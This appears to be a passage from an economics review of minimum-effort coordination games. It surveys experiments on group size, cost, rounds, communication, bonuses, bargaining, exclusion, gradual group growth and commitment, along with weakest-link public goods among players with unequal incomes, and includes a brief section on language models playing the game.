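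Weber's own experiment shows this in five groups of twelve, which played for twelve rounds as a comparison for groups that he built up from pairs. Every payoff was forty cents lower than in the 1990 experiment, so a player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 lost thirty cents. By the fourth round, 13 of the 60 players were choosing 1 and only 3 were choosing 7. The other 44 chose numbers in between, and 22 of them chose 4, the most common choice. The minimum was already 1 in four of the five groups, and it later fell to 1 in the fifth.

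Other laboratories have found the same collapse. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), a survey of coordination experiments, lists four studies that reran the 1990 game with its original payoffs and groups of 6 to 14, and several more with similar payoffs and slightly more or fewer effort levels. Most of these studies used the plain game only as a baseline for testing some improvement, so the researchers had no particular interest in seeing coordination fail.

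### The cost of effort

Goeree and Holt varied the cost of effort in a game where two players each chose an effort from 110 to 170. Each player earned the lower of the two efforts minus a cost of either 0.1 or 0.9, depending on the version, for each unit of their own effort. A player who goes from 110 to 170 risks 6 to gain 54 at the low cost, but risks 54 to gain 6 at the high cost.

People respond strongly to the cost of effort. Devetag and Ortmann report that in Goeree and Holt's experiments, randomly matched players reached the best equilibrium significantly more often when effort cost less, in both pairs and groups of three. Logit equilibrium fits this result better than theories in which players simply move toward their best reply.

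The cost of effort also affects how fast a group settles. *Designing Experiments with Computational Testbeds* (Myung and Romero, 2009) used computer simulations of the game to derive predictions, then tested them on people. As effort became more expensive, groups converged to lower levels and did so sooner. However, average earnings did not fall steadily as the cost rose. A likely reason is that groups waste effort while falling to the lowest level, so of two groups that both end at 1, the one that gets there sooner earns more.

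Gärtner and colleagues raised the stakes by multiplying every payoff by five in about half of their groups, which left the ratio of cost to benefit unchanged. The best possible round paid about $0.16 with low stakes and $0.81 with high stakes. Efforts did not differ noticeably, and 4 of 36 low-stakes groups finished at the best equilibrium, compared with 3 of 42 high-stakes groups. Over fifty rounds, players switched effort levels 29 percent of the time with low stakes and 18 percent with high stakes, but the extra switching did not lead the low-stakes groups to better outcomes. The logit rule also implies more switching when payoffs are small, because a given amount of noise then matters more.

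### The number of rounds

Most experiments last about ten rounds, and a group might need longer to raise its effort. A player who expects to play ninety rounds can risk choosing a high effort in a few of them, in the hope that others will follow.

In 1998, Siegfried Berninghaus and Karl-Martin Ehrhart tested how the number of rounds affects coordination, using groups of eight that played 10, 30 or 90 rounds. One in six groups reached the best equilibrium with 10 rounds, three in six with 30, and five in six with 90. Half of the groups that played 90 rounds started below the best equilibrium and later reached it, which hardly ever happens in shorter experiments.

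The result had two possible explanations. Players in the longer versions may have been more patient because they had more rounds ahead of them, or more willing to experiment because each experiment cost less. Berninghaus and Ehrhart had kept the total amount of money the same, so a round in the longest version was worth a ninth of a round in the shortest. Weber interpreted the result as an effect of changed incentives. To separate the two explanations, Gärtner and colleagues varied the number of rounds (10 or 50) and the stakes independently, with 312 participants in Copenhagen.

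They found no effect of playing 50 rounds instead of 10. Three of the 38 groups that played 10 rounds reached the best equilibrium, and so did 4 of the 40 that played 50. Only two of those 40 groups moved up to it from a lower level. With this sample, they had a more than 94 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Berninghaus and Ehrhart had found between 10 and 30 rounds.

First-round choices were similar in the two studies, but later choices differed. The table shows what players chose in the round after they saw the minimum. The ranges for Copenhagen cover the low-stakes and high-stakes versions.

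| | Berninghaus and Ehrhart, 10 rounds | 30 rounds | 90 rounds | Gärtner and colleagues, 10 rounds | 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that reached the best equilibrium | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 38 | 4 of 40 |
| Players at the minimum who then raised their effort | 48% | 68% | 62% | 18–24% | 8–19% |
| Players above the minimum who then lowered theirs | 43% | 31% | 21% | 61–62% | 51–71% |

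The last row is harder to interpret because it also counts players in groups that had already reached the top together. These players had no reason to move, so successful groups lower the figure. The row above it doesn't have this problem, and it shows a large difference between the experiments. Players at the bottom usually tried a higher number next time in the earlier experiment, but usually stayed where they were in Copenhagen.

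It is not clear why. Berninghaus and Ehrhart gave players a time limit, which was shorter when there were more rounds, and anyone who missed it automatically repeated their last choice. This rule could have kept some people at high efforts, but it cannot explain why those at the minimum moved up. The Copenhagen players faced a higher relative cost, with b/a at two thirds instead of one half, but their groups had four members instead of eight. Under the break-even condition, a Copenhagen player needed to think each of the others about 87 percent likely to choose 7, compared with 91 percent in the earlier game, so by that measure the Copenhagen game was slightly easier. The higher cost did make leading by example less attractive, since the cost of a unit of unmatched effort took two successful rounds to recover instead of one, but fifty rounds leave plenty of time for that.

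The later result deserves more weight because that experiment had about forty groups for each length, while the earlier one had six in each version. The later result is also consistent with a related experiment by Leng and colleagues (2018), in which players who could revise their efforts every 0.3 seconds for a minute at a time coordinated no better than players who chose once per round.

When Gärtner and colleagues reshuffled their groups, average effort jumped and then sank again within a few rounds. The same happened when they only announced ten more rounds with the same partners. The players were willing to raise their effort again when something gave them a reason to think the others might, so they had not come to believe that low effort was right in itself.

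### Differences between players

Gärtner and colleagues used questionnaires and side tasks to find out which people choose higher efforts. Effort was most strongly linked to scores on the cognitive reflection test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People who did well on it chose higher efforts in the first round, and a group's average score was the only trait measure that predicted its final minimum. Trusting people also started higher, and risk-averse people started lower. After the first round, trusting players were more likely than others to stay above the previous round's minimum.

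Nationality may matter as well. Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann reported in 2010 that, in groups of four to nine, Danish participants were much more likely than others to reach the best equilibrium. Gärtner and colleagues, also working in Copenhagen, therefore made their game harder by raising the relative cost of effort. Their Danish participants chose higher numbers than others in the first round, but much of the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for traits such as trust. Groups with more Danes did not end up with higher minimums.

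### Is coordination failure the exception?

After the early experiments, many economists concluded that coordination failure was common. Devetag and Ortmann conclude instead that it is probably "the exception rather than the rule", in the laboratory and outside it.

They argue that the early experiments combined several conditions that make coordination hard, and that changing those conditions often brings success. The 1990 experiment had large groups, costly effort and little feedback. The other influential early study, by Russell Cooper and three colleagues, used a stag hunt in which two players earned 1,000 points each if both took the risky option. A player who took it alone earned nothing, while the safe option always earned 800. Taking the risk therefore made sense only if a player was at least 80 percent sure that the other would take it too. Partners also changed from round to round,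 so players had no reason to take the risk just to teach a partner to do the same. Pairs often failed in that game, but fixed pairs rarely failed in the minimum-effort game with standard payoffs, where being 50 percent sure was enough.

Devetag and Ortmann describe other design changes that helped. Jordi Brandts and David Cooper raised the payoff of the best equilibrium while keeping that of the worst constant, and more groups succeeded. Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin let players choose among 101 effort levels instead of seven and doubled the number of rounds, and players tended to raise their effort gradually. Devetag and Ortmann suspect that both changes contributed. Given the later evidence from Copenhagen, the finer scale looks like the better explanation, since it lets a player test the others' willingness with a very small step, at little risk.

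Devetag and Ortmann also question a comparison that had made the minimum rule look especially harmful. In 1991, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil published a second experiment, in which groups of nine were rewarded according to their median effort. These groups did not collapse, and with a few minor exceptions they settled within ten rounds on their first-round median. The median rule may have helped, because one careless player cannot move the median, but the experiment also changed the penalty for being out of line. In the minimum game, each unit above the minimum cost ten cents. In the median game, a player one unit from the median lost only five cents, while a player six units away lost $1.80. Either the smaller penalty for small deviations or the heavy penalty for large ones could have helped to hold a group in place. Devetag and Ortmann are right that the two experiments cannot separate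 the effect of the rule from the effect of the penalties.

Large groups are the hardest evidence for them to explain. In Weber's table, all 14 groups with eight or more members had a minimum of 1 by the fifth round, and his own five groups of twelve also reached that minimum. Devetag and Ortmann list further replications. Berninghaus and Ehrhart's groups of eight are an exception, and perhaps some of the Danish groups are too, but nobody has reliably produced high effort in a group of twelve or more that started at full size with costly effort and no outside help. Small groups can fail too. In Copenhagen, 71 of 78 groups of four did not finish at the best equilibrium, although many stayed above the worst one.

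Whether failure is the exception therefore depends on which situations one counts. Devetag and Ortmann have good evidence that it is not inevitable in games with several equilibria, and that pairs who stay together usually avoid it. But one cannot tell from a tally of experiments how common failure is in general, because the experimenters decide how many groups will be large and how much effort will cost. To extend the claim to firms and communities, one would need to know how often their joint projects resemble fifteen strangers who don't communicate rather than two colleagues who work together every day.

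### Language models

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) gave the game to 41 large language models whose weights anyone can download. Ten players chose efforts from 0 to 10 for five rounds, and each earned twice the minimum effort minus its own effort, the same ratio of cost to benefit as in the 1990 experiment. The models did much better than people usually do in groups of that size, with 64 percent of results within a fifth of the optimum. Several small models chose almost exactly 10 every time, while three larger ones averaged between 6.1 and 9.5. But the comparison with people is loose. The standard instructions told the models that the best outcome for everyone was for all players to choose 10, which makes 10 an obvious choice. Copies of one model are also likely to reason alike, which removes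 much of the doubt about the other players that makes the game hard for people. Finally, Kumar and colleagues measured average effort, which can be high even when a single low choice has wiped out the group's reward.

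## What helps a group reach the efficient outcome?

In a group of five playing for the standard payoffs, choosing 7 makes sense only if a player thinks each of the others is at least 84 percent likely to choose it too. Experimenters have tried to get groups over that threshold by giving players more confidence in one another, changing the payoffs, changing who plays with whom, and letting players bind themselves in advance.

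### Changing what players expect

The obvious remedy is to let players communicate. Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann tested this with eight groups of nine players and the standard payoffs. Before each of eight rounds, every player made a non-binding announcement of the number they meant to choose, and everyone saw all the announcements. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, in *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, work out from the players' earnings that only one group unanimously chose 7 in every round.

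That is a strict test, because a single lower choice out of 72 fails it. The other seven groups coordinated to varying degrees, while the two silent groups of nine in Weber's table both had a minimum of 1 by the fifth round. Announcements therefore probably help groups of this size, but they do not reliably lead to the efficient outcome.

Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit tested a message from the experimenters. Their students played in groups of five, with seven effort levels and the standard ratio of cost to benefit. After the students had played five rounds without help, the experimenters told them to pick the highest effort from then on and pointed out that everyone would earn the most if they all did so. In some sessions, each student received the message on paper and knew that the others had the same sheet. In other sessions, the experimenter also read it aloud.

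In groups that stayed together, all members chose the highest effort in 1 percent of rounds before the message. That share rose to 56 percent with the paper message and to 88 percent when the experimenter read it aloud. The message had little effect when groups changed after every round, raising the share from zero to 8 percent on paper and 5 percent aloud.

Reading the sheet aloud can help even when everyone already has a copy. A student who has only the sheet may wonder whether the others read it, or whether they think that everyone else did. Hearing it together removes some of that doubt. Before the message, 17 percent of students in the fixed groups predicted that their group's average choice would be the highest effort. Afterwards, 63 percent predicted it with the paper message and 83 percent with the spoken one. The difference between the two messages is not statistically significant,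 but a small difference in beliefs can matter a great deal when one doubtful person out of five is enough to lower the minimum.

In the changing groups, about half the students made the same optimistic prediction after either message, and effort jumped for a round before sinking again. One good round is much weaker evidence of how the other players will act next in a changing group than in a fixed group, where each player meets the same four people again.

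Chaudhuri, Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher found that advice from earlier players also had to be public to work. Groups of eight played ten rounds, and then each member wrote advice for a successor in the next group. Advisers had a reason to help because each also received an amount equal to the successor's earnings. The advice led later groups to the best equilibrium only if every member received all of it and the experimenter also read it aloud.

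### Changing the payoffs

With a bonus for success, players need less confidence that the others will choose the highest effort before it makes sense to choose it themselves. In the changing groups, where messages had failed, Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit offered each player an extra 50 cents whenever all five chose the highest effort. This raised the best payoff from NZ$0.85 to NZ$1.35. A player who chose the highest effort still earned NZ$0.25 if someone else chose the lowest, while choosing the lowest guaranteed NZ$0.55.

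With the bonus, a player breaks even on the highest effort when the chance that all four others choose it is 27 percent, down from 50 percent without the bonus. If the others choose independently, the break-even chance for each falls from 84 to 72 percent. The bonus worked much better than the messages had. With it, the minimum was at one of the top two levels in 66 percent of rounds and never at the lowest.

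In one session with 15 students, however, the experimenters described the same bonus on paper without reading it aloud, and it did no better than a message with no money attached. One session is weak evidence, but it suggests that a bonus works partly by giving players a reason to expect the others to respond to it.

Jordi Brandts and David Cooper ran experiments with small firms, each with a manager and four workers who had become stuck at low effort. Bonuses raised effort in many of the firms, but large bonuses worked no better than small ones. In a later experiment, managers who could also talk to their workers raised effort more by talking than by increasing the bonus.

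If a bonus mainly changes expectations, a firm might be able to withdraw it once effort has risen, because high effort is an equilibrium without the bonus too. Weber suggests a temporary change in payoffs of this kind. The 1990 experiment gives some reason for caution, since groups that had chosen 7 while effort was free reduced their effort sharply when the cost returned. But those players had risked nothing by choosing 7. Workers who earn a bonus still risk wasting their effort, so their past choices are better evidence of what they will do when the bonus ends.

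The best-known field case is Continental Airlines, which recovered sharply after 1995. Marc Knez and Duncan Simester studied its firm-wide bonus in 2001, and Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit cite their account as an example of a company overcoming coordination failure. The work of an airline's ground crews is close to the model, but Knez and Simester's explanation also involves mutual monitoring, meaning co-workers could see who was holding things up. Most laboratory players learn only the group's minimum. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a bonus would do among people who cannot watch one another work.

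Rivalry with another group can also raise effort. Gary Bornstein, Uri Gneezy and Rosemarie Nagel had groups compete, and *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) reports that groups that had to outperform each other were more likely to reach better equilibria. When groups compete, a low choice loses the group its chance of winning as well as the usual reward.

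### Bargaining over the reward

Bonuses require extra money, but a group can also strengthen its incentives by dividing the existing reward unequally, so that those who put in more get more. For example, the law firms that worked together on the case against BP over the 2010 oil spill negotiated their shares of the fee after the settlement.

Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis (2025), in *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games*, had groups of five play ten games, with new partners each time. Each player had 60 tokens and could contribute any number of them. The group's fund was ten times the lowest contribution. In the comparison version, the members shared the fund equally. In the bargaining version, they saw what everyone had contributed, and then a randomly chosen member proposed how to divide the fund. The proposal passed if at least three of the five voted for it. If it failed,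 they tried again.

Average contributions started between 31 and 38 tokens in every version, so people apparently did not foresee the effect of bargaining. Under the equal split, contributions fell toward zero and averaged 17 tokens over the ten games. With bargaining, they stayed high and averaged 38. When members had to bargain without seeing one another's contributions, the average was about 18, almost the same as without bargaining.

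The incentive is clearest when members divide the fund in exact proportion to their contributions. Suppose all five have contributed the same amount, and one of them adds a token. The minimum doesn't change, so the fund stays the same, but that member's share of it grows. With these payoffs, the increase is worth about 1.6 tokens, which is more than the token added. Any common contribution between 0 and 60 therefore stops being an equilibrium. Only 0 and 60 remain, because at 0 there is no fund to share and at 60 nobody can contribute more.

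Actual divisions were less regular but had the same effect. When contributions were visible, each additional token a player contributed was associated with about 1.75 more tokens from the fund, compared with 0.44 under the equal split. Members who had contributed at least the group median rewarded contributions more strongly in their proposals than other members did, and they made three quarters of the proposals that passed.

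Open bargaining raised welfare less than it raised effort. Groups that bargained openly earned 60 percent of the maximum, compared with 43 percent under the equal split. But players kept any tokens they did not contribute, so a group that contributed nothing would have earned 50 percent. Open bargaining therefore achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain over contributing nothing. The figures imply that the lowest contribution in a group averaged about 25 tokens, well below the overall average of 38, and everything above the minimum was wasted. A rule that rewards people for contributing more than their partners also encourages this waste.

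Contributions also depend on who makes the proposals. When members could endorse one another for the role, contributions rose in three sessions and fell in the other three. They ended up higher in sessions where players had mostly endorsed high contributors. Baranski and colleagues then made each member's chance of proposing proportional to his or her contribution, and average contributions rose above those in the original bargaining version.

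*The Team Allocator Game* (Karakostas, Kocher and colleagues, 2021) found that letting one member of a four-person team divide the reward freely raised contributions when the reward depended on their sum, but had no effect when it depended on the minimum. The results may differ from those under majority rule because members of such a team have to trust one person to be fair as well as everyone to contribute, whereas a majority-rule proposal has to satisfy at least three people. However, the two experiments also differed in group size and in whether partners changed.

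### Changing who is in the group

A group can threaten to exclude people who do too little, but the effect depends on what they are excluded from. In *Excludability*, Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015) had teams of four play under a rule that took away the lowest contributor's share of the reward. Members who tied for lowest all lost their shares, unless all four had contributed the same amount.

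When the reward depended on the average contribution, a rule denying the lowest contributor a share raised contributions from 31 to 88 percent of what players had. In the weakest-link version, contributions went from 22 to 44 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only six teams playing with the rule and six without. Teams in this version earned 52 percent of the maximum with or without the rule, barely more than the 50 percent they would have earned by contributing nothing. Even under the rule, the lowest contribution still set the reward for everyone else.

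The rule worked better when the remaining members divided the forfeited shares among themselves. Contributions then averaged 77 percent, and teams earned 72 percent of the maximum. If all four members contribute 10, each receives 20 from the project. A member who contributes 11 instead excludes the other three and collects all 80. As with proportional bargaining, contributing slightly more than the others becomes very profitable, and the only remaining equilibria are full contribution and zero contribution.

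Riedl and colleagues let players exclude one another from the project. In groups of 8 or 24, each player chose an effort and named the people they wanted to play with. Two players interacted only if both agreed, and only the efforts of a player's partners could lower that player's minimum. To give players a reason to want more partners, the experimenters multiplied the standard payoff by the fraction of possible partners a player interacted with.

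| | 8 players, fixed | 8 players, free choice | 24 players, fixed | 24 players, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 8 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Average effort | 4.00 | 6.85 | 1.78 | 6.83 |
| Average minimum | 2.93 | 6.27 | 1.00 | 5.41 |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 61% | 88% | 48% | 78% |

These are averages over all thirty rounds, including the early ones, when players were still adjusting their choices. In the groups of 24, the share of possible pairs that interacted fell from 88 percent in the first round to 59 percent in the third, as people dropped partners who had chosen low numbers. From the eleventh round on, the share was at least 97 percent, because nearly everyone was choosing 7 by then and players had little reason to exclude anyone.

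In the groups of eight, players dropped a partner 38 percent of the time when that partner had just set their minimum, but less than 1 percent of the time when the partner's effort was at least as high as their own. Of the low contributors who lost a partner in this way, 72 percent raised their effort in the next round. About half the time, dropping a partner reduced the player's own earnings in that round, because the loss of partners outweighed any rise in the minimum.

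Free choice also made low effort less safe. A player who chose 1 could no longer count on 70 points, because players earned nothing if everyone rejected them.

Riedl and colleagues had also modeled players who respond only to the previous round and occasionally make mistakes. The model predicts that everyone ends up linked to everyone else at the lowest effort, whether or not players can choose their partners. It leaves out players who accept a loss now to teach a partner to choose a higher effort, as many of the excluders seem to have done.

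The experiment tested partner choice under favorable conditions. Players could look up everyone's past efforts, including those of people they had never played with, and they could drop one person while keeping the rest. Someone who has to leave a whole team to get away from its bad members loses the good ones too.

### Growing a group

Weber's remedy was to start with two people, who usually coordinate well, and add the others slowly. He gave nine pairs several rounds to settle and then added newcomers, nearly always one at a time, until each group had twelve members. Everyone knew the schedule in advance. The newcomers had seen the minimum in every round from the start, and the existing members knew this.

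Three of the nine groups kept a minimum of 7 as they grew to twelve members. Two others had minimums of 5 and 3 when they reached full size and mostly stayed there. A sixth group had a minimum of 4 at full size and then fell to 1, and the remaining three had already fallen to 1 by the time the twelfth member joined. These results are mixed but much better than those of the groups that started with twelve members, none of which ever had a minimum above 4.

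The newcomers' knowledge of the earlier rounds was essential. In three further groups, people waited in another room until their turn came and did not know how those rounds had gone. All three groups were at 1 by the time they had eight members. At least six of the ten newcomers in each group opened with a number below 7, so the result was not due to one unusually timid person.

Weber explains the difference with an extension of Crawford's learning model. In the model, newcomers who have seen the group's record adjust their first choice toward its last minimum, while those who have not choose as though the game were just beginning. Existing members know that uninformed newcomers do this, so they become less sure of everyone's choices.

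A shared history can also make coordination harder. In one of the failed groups, the minimum had dropped by one when new members joined, and people came to expect this. Several of them then lowered their choices in advance, which caused another drop.

The pace of growth also matters. In a later experiment, Weber put a participant in charge of each group's growth. All four managers expanded too fast at first, and minimum effort fell. Two started over, added people more slowly, and ended with groups of twelve at minimums of 6 and 7. A fixed schedule may therefore understate how much growth can help, because it keeps adding people even when coordination is failing.

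### Selling places

An auction for the right to play might select optimistic players and also show each of them that the others are optimistic. Someone who pays 100 points for a place would lose money unless the minimum effort reached 4. Anyone who sees that price can infer that the other winners expect a minimum of at least 4. In 1993 van Huyck, Battalio and Beil found that auctions led players to the efficient outcome when the reward depended on the median effort.

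*Bidding with money or action plans* (Sherstyuk, Karmanskaya and Teslia, 2016) tested the idea with the minimum rule. Eight people bid for four places in the standard game, in which a player can earn at most 130 points. The average minimum effort was 4.3, compared with 2.8 in ordinary groups of four. But the winners paid an average of 112 points a round and earned only 91 from the game. A high price is a useful signal only if people pay no more than they expect to earn, and these bidders often paid too much.

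### Binding commitments

Sherstyuk and colleagues also let people bid with effort instead of money. All eight proposed an effort level, and the four with the highest proposals won the places for free, with ties broken at random. In one version the winners had to carry out their proposals, while in the other they could revise them after learning the lowest winning proposal.

When proposals were binding, everyone was proposing 7 by the second round, and the average minimum was 6.97. When winners could change their minds, everyone proposed 7 in every round, but the average minimum was only 5.33. Two of the five groups stayed at 7 from the beginning, while the other three fluctuated below it. Since nobody could win a place without proposing 7, the proposals were a poor guide to what people would do. This comparison shows how much commitment can add to communication. Ala Avoyan and João Ramos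 studied the two together in a 2023 article.

Binding proposals work because people compete for places. If all eight propose 1, each has an even chance of a place worth 70 points, so each earns 35 on average. Someone who proposes 2 instead is sure of a place and earns 60. The same reasoning applies at every level below 7, so everyone proposing 7 is the only equilibrium. However, the method needs more candidates than places, and candidates without a place earn nothing.

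Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, propose a kind of commitment that every player makes. Each player submits a rule, called a reaction function, that fixes their effort for every combination of efforts the others might make. An outcome can take effect only if every player's effort is what their own rule requires given the efforts of the others.

The recommended rule is to match the lowest effort among the other players. If another player chooses 1, a player committed to matching also chooses 1 and earns $0.70, instead of the $0.10 that a fixed choice of 7 would earn. If everyone else is willing to choose 7, the same commitment earns $1.30. A player who follows this rule doesn't have to guess what the others will do, because it never requires more effort than the lowest effort among them.

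Players need some way to make such promises binding. Gudmundsson and Hougaard suggest smart contracts, blockchain programs that nobody can alter once they are in place. Each player would deposit the most they might have to invest. A coordinating program would then find an outcome consistent with all the rules, make the investments and return the rest of the money.

They also prove that matching is the only rule with two attractive properties. It depends only on what affects the player's own payoff, which here is the lowest effort among the others. If all the others follow some common rule, a player who matches does at least as well as one who also follows that rule.

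If everyone commits to matching, however, the rules allow any common effort level from 1 to 7. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that players judge a set of rules by the best outcome it allows. In practice, somebody would have to write the program to select that outcome, for example by starting everyone at 7 and lowering efforts only where a rule requires it. Players who all match should accept this, since they all prefer the highest level, but the program rather than the matching rule would be solving the coordination problem.

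Matching is also not always the best reply. Suppose a partner commits to choosing 6 if the other player chooses 7, and 1 otherwise. A player who chooses 7 then earns $1.10, while a player who matches ends up at 1 and earns $0.70. Gudmundsson and Hougaard show that such cases do not arise if effort costs enough and all the other players use rules that never lower their own effort when someone else's rises. With the standard reward of $0.20 per unit of the minimum, effort would have to cost more than about $0.167 per unit instead of $0.10.

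These results are mathematical, and the paper does not test them on people. Conditional commitments could work for several investors in a shared venture, because a program can hold their deposits and pay them out. It would be much harder to write a contract that made a cleaning crew work exactly as carefully as the least careful of the other crews.

### Which remedies work in large groups?

Most of these experiments used small groups. The spoken message, the bonuses and the bargaining worked with five people, and redistributing the forfeited shares worked with four. The advice experiment had groups of eight. These results don't show what would happen with fifteen, where the standard game requires each player to be 95 percent sure that each of the others will choose the highest effort. Only gradual growth and free choice of partners have brought groups of twelve or more to the highest effort.

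The benefit of partner choice increases with group size. Suppose one member of a group chooses 1 and all the others choose 7. A player at 7 who keeps the low member as a partner earns 10 points. Dropping that member raises the player's earnings to 111 points in a group of 8 and to 124 in a group of 24, because one partner is a smaller fraction of the larger group. In a fixed group of any size, nobody can drop the low member, so the minimum is 1 for everyone. The evidence for groups of 24 comes from only three groups with free choice.

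Growing a group is riskier when the target size is larger. In Weber's grown groups, 24 of the 34 falls in the minimum happened just as the group expanded. If each newcomer had a 95 percent chance of joining without causing a fall, a pair would have about a 60 percent chance of reaching twelve members without one, but only about a 32 percent chance of reaching 24. A manager who can pause or start over should do better than these odds.

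Group size should have little effect on how well binding commitments work, since they leave players with little to guess. For effort proposals with the standard payoffs, the proof by Sherstyuk and colleagues requires slightly more than one in seven candidates to be left out of the group. Filling fifteen places would therefore take at least eighteen candidates. Matching rules need no spare candidates, but their success in large groups is so far only a prediction.

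Excluding low contributors is the best-tested remedy for large groups, but many weakest-link projects don't allow it. Riedl's players could drop a low contributor and continue with slightly smaller payoffs. An airport crew cannot drop the fuel team, and the islanders of Anarchia cannot leave out the neighbor with the lowest dyke. When every member is indispensable, a large group has to build up slowly, find a way to make promises binding, or rely on messages and incentives that have so far been shown to work only in small groups.

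## What happens when people in one project have unequal means?

In the games described so far, nearly all the players had the same payoffs, so they agreed on the best outcome but had trouble reaching it. Players with unequal means may disagree about how much effort is worth making. A poor country and a rich one both gain from controlling an epidemic, but the poor country gives up more important things to pay for its share.

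### The lowest preferred level

Suppose two people share one weakest-link good. Each divides their income between private spending and a contribution to the good, and each person's utility is their private spending multiplied by the level of the good.

If a person with income w could count on the other to match any contribution g, their utility would be (w − g)·g, which is highest at their preferred level, where g is half of w. The best reply is to match the other person's contribution up to that level and to stay at half of w if the other contributes more, because any more of the good would not be worth the private spending given up for it.

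When two people have incomes of 10 each, both prefer a level of 5, which leaves each with 5 to spend privately and a utility of 5 × 5 = 25. With incomes of 4 and 16, the total is the same, but the poorer person prefers a level of 2 and the richer person prefers 8. At level 2, the poorer person has 2 left and a utility of 4, while the richer person has 14 left and a utility of 28. Level 3 would raise the richer person's utility to 39 but lower the poorer person's to 3, so the poorer person would go back to 2. The richer person cannot raise the level alone because the lower contribution sets it.

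Lower levels are equilibria too, as in the standard game. *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) proves that, for any number of players and a wide range of preferences, the equilibria are exactly the common levels from zero up to the lowest preferred level.

The cap depends on preferences as well as income. Someone with an income of 10 who wants to spend only a fifth of it on the good also has a preferred level of 2. A group with equal incomes can therefore have the same low cap as a group with very unequal incomes.

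In experiments, people seem to follow the lowest contributor. In *Conditional cooperation in two public goods games*, Croson, Fatas and Neugebauer found that participants in a weakest-link game matched the minimum of the others' contributions. In a game where contributions were added together, participants matched the others' contributions more generally.

### When the richer person gains by giving money away

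Because the poorer person's income limits the level, the richer person may gain by giving them some income. Suppose the person with 16 gives 8/3 to the person with 4 before anyone contributes. The poorer person then has 20/3 and prefers a level of 10/3.

| | Income of poorer and richer | Level of the good | Utility of poorer | Utility of richer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal incomes | 10 and 10 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
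| Unequal incomes | 4 and 16 | 2 | 4 | 28 |
| Unequal incomes, after the gift | 6.67 and 13.33 | 3.33 | 11.1 | 33.3 |

Both people gain, even though the recipient is free to spend the gift on anything. The recipient spends half of it privately and contributes the other half, so raising the level of the good by one unit takes three units of the giver's money: two as a gift and one as an extra contribution. Before the gift, the richer person has 14 units of private spending and only 2 of the good, and would pay up to 7 per unit (14 divided by 2) for a little more of the good. Giving more stops being worthwhile when that rate falls to 3, at a gift of 8/3.

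If the poorer person has less than a third of the two people's total income, the richer one does best to give them just enough to reach a third. Otherwise, the richer one does best to give nothing. Incomes of 1 and 19 therefore lead to the same final outcome as incomes of 4 and 16. These results follow from a formula in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007).

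A gift works less well when the cap is low because one person has little interest in the good. In the example of two people with incomes of 10, suppose one wants to spend only a fifth of any income on the good. To raise the level by one unit, the keener person would have to give the other five units, since only a fifth of the gift would go to the good, and contribute one more unit to match. At level 2, the keener person would pay at most 4 for that increase, not the required 6, so no gift is worthwhile.

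Economists developed this argument in the 1990s, after Hirshleifer's article on the dykes of Anarchia. Simon Vicary wrote in 1990 that such transfers can "involve no altruism on the part of donors". Richard Cornes studied them in 1993, and in 2002 Vicary and Todd Sandler compared gifts of money with help in kind, where the donor pays directly for part of the recipient's contribution. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, note that in some of these models the case for giving money is stronger if the recipient can provide the good more cheaply than the donor.

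In the example with incomes of 4 and 16, help in kind has the same effect as money. If the richer person puts 8/3 toward the poorer person's contribution, the poorer one cuts their own spending on the good from 2 to 2/3, and the level is again 10/3. But when incomes are 2 and 18, the richer person does best to pay for both contributions, at 4.5 each. This gives the richer person a utility of 40.5 and the poorer one 9, compared with 33.3 and 11.1 after the richer person's best gift of money. Either kind of help leaves both people better off than none, but the richer person prefers to give in kind and the poorer one would rather have the money.

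Gifts have a very different effect when contributions add up. In the standard model of that case, by Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian, moving a little income from one contributor to another doesn't change the level of the good or anyone's private spending. Suppose two people have incomes of 8 and 12 and the same utility function as before, but the level of the good is now the sum of their contributions. They contribute 4/3 and 16/3. If the richer one gives the other a unit of money, the recipient contributes one unit more and the giver one unit less, so both utilities stay the same.

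This neutrality holds only as long as both people contribute. With incomes of 4 and 16, the poorer person contributes nothing and the richer one contributes 8, giving them utilities of 32 and 64. A gift of 8/3 from the richer person to the poorer one would lower the donor's utility to 44.4, because the donor can provide the good without the poorer person's help. Under the minimum rule, the same gift benefits the donor.

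### Will people reach the cap?

The argument for giving assumes that people reach the highest level they can sustain, both before and after the gift. If the two people with incomes of 4 and 16 were stuck at level 1, the gift would make the poorer one willing to contribute more, but it might not change what either expects of the other. If they stayed at level 1, the richer person's utility would fall from 15 to about 12.3.

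Hirshleifer thought people would naturally settle on the best equilibrium. Cornes and Hartley question this by studying rules slightly less strict than the minimum rule, under which the lowest contribution matters most but the others still count a little. Under broad conditions, games with such rules have only one equilibrium. Moving the rule closer to the minimum rule shows which of the minimum-rule game's many equilibria this single equilibrium approaches.

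This equilibrium is not the best one when the players are identical. With two people who have incomes of 10 and the utility used above, the level approaches 3.33 instead of 5. With fifteen people it approaches about 0.63. When everyone is at the same level, a person who adds a unit raises the good by only about 1/n of a unit, so each person acts as though the good cost n times as much. The potential function contains the same factor n. The level in a large group can therefore be far below the cap even when its members have equal means.

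### Agreements between unequal players

A gift of money raises the cap only if the recipient, once richer, wants more of the good. A firm or government that simply weighs a project's benefits against its costs may not want more. Caparrós and Finus study players of this kind, who may differ in both benefits and costs, and ask whether they would sign an agreement to provide more.

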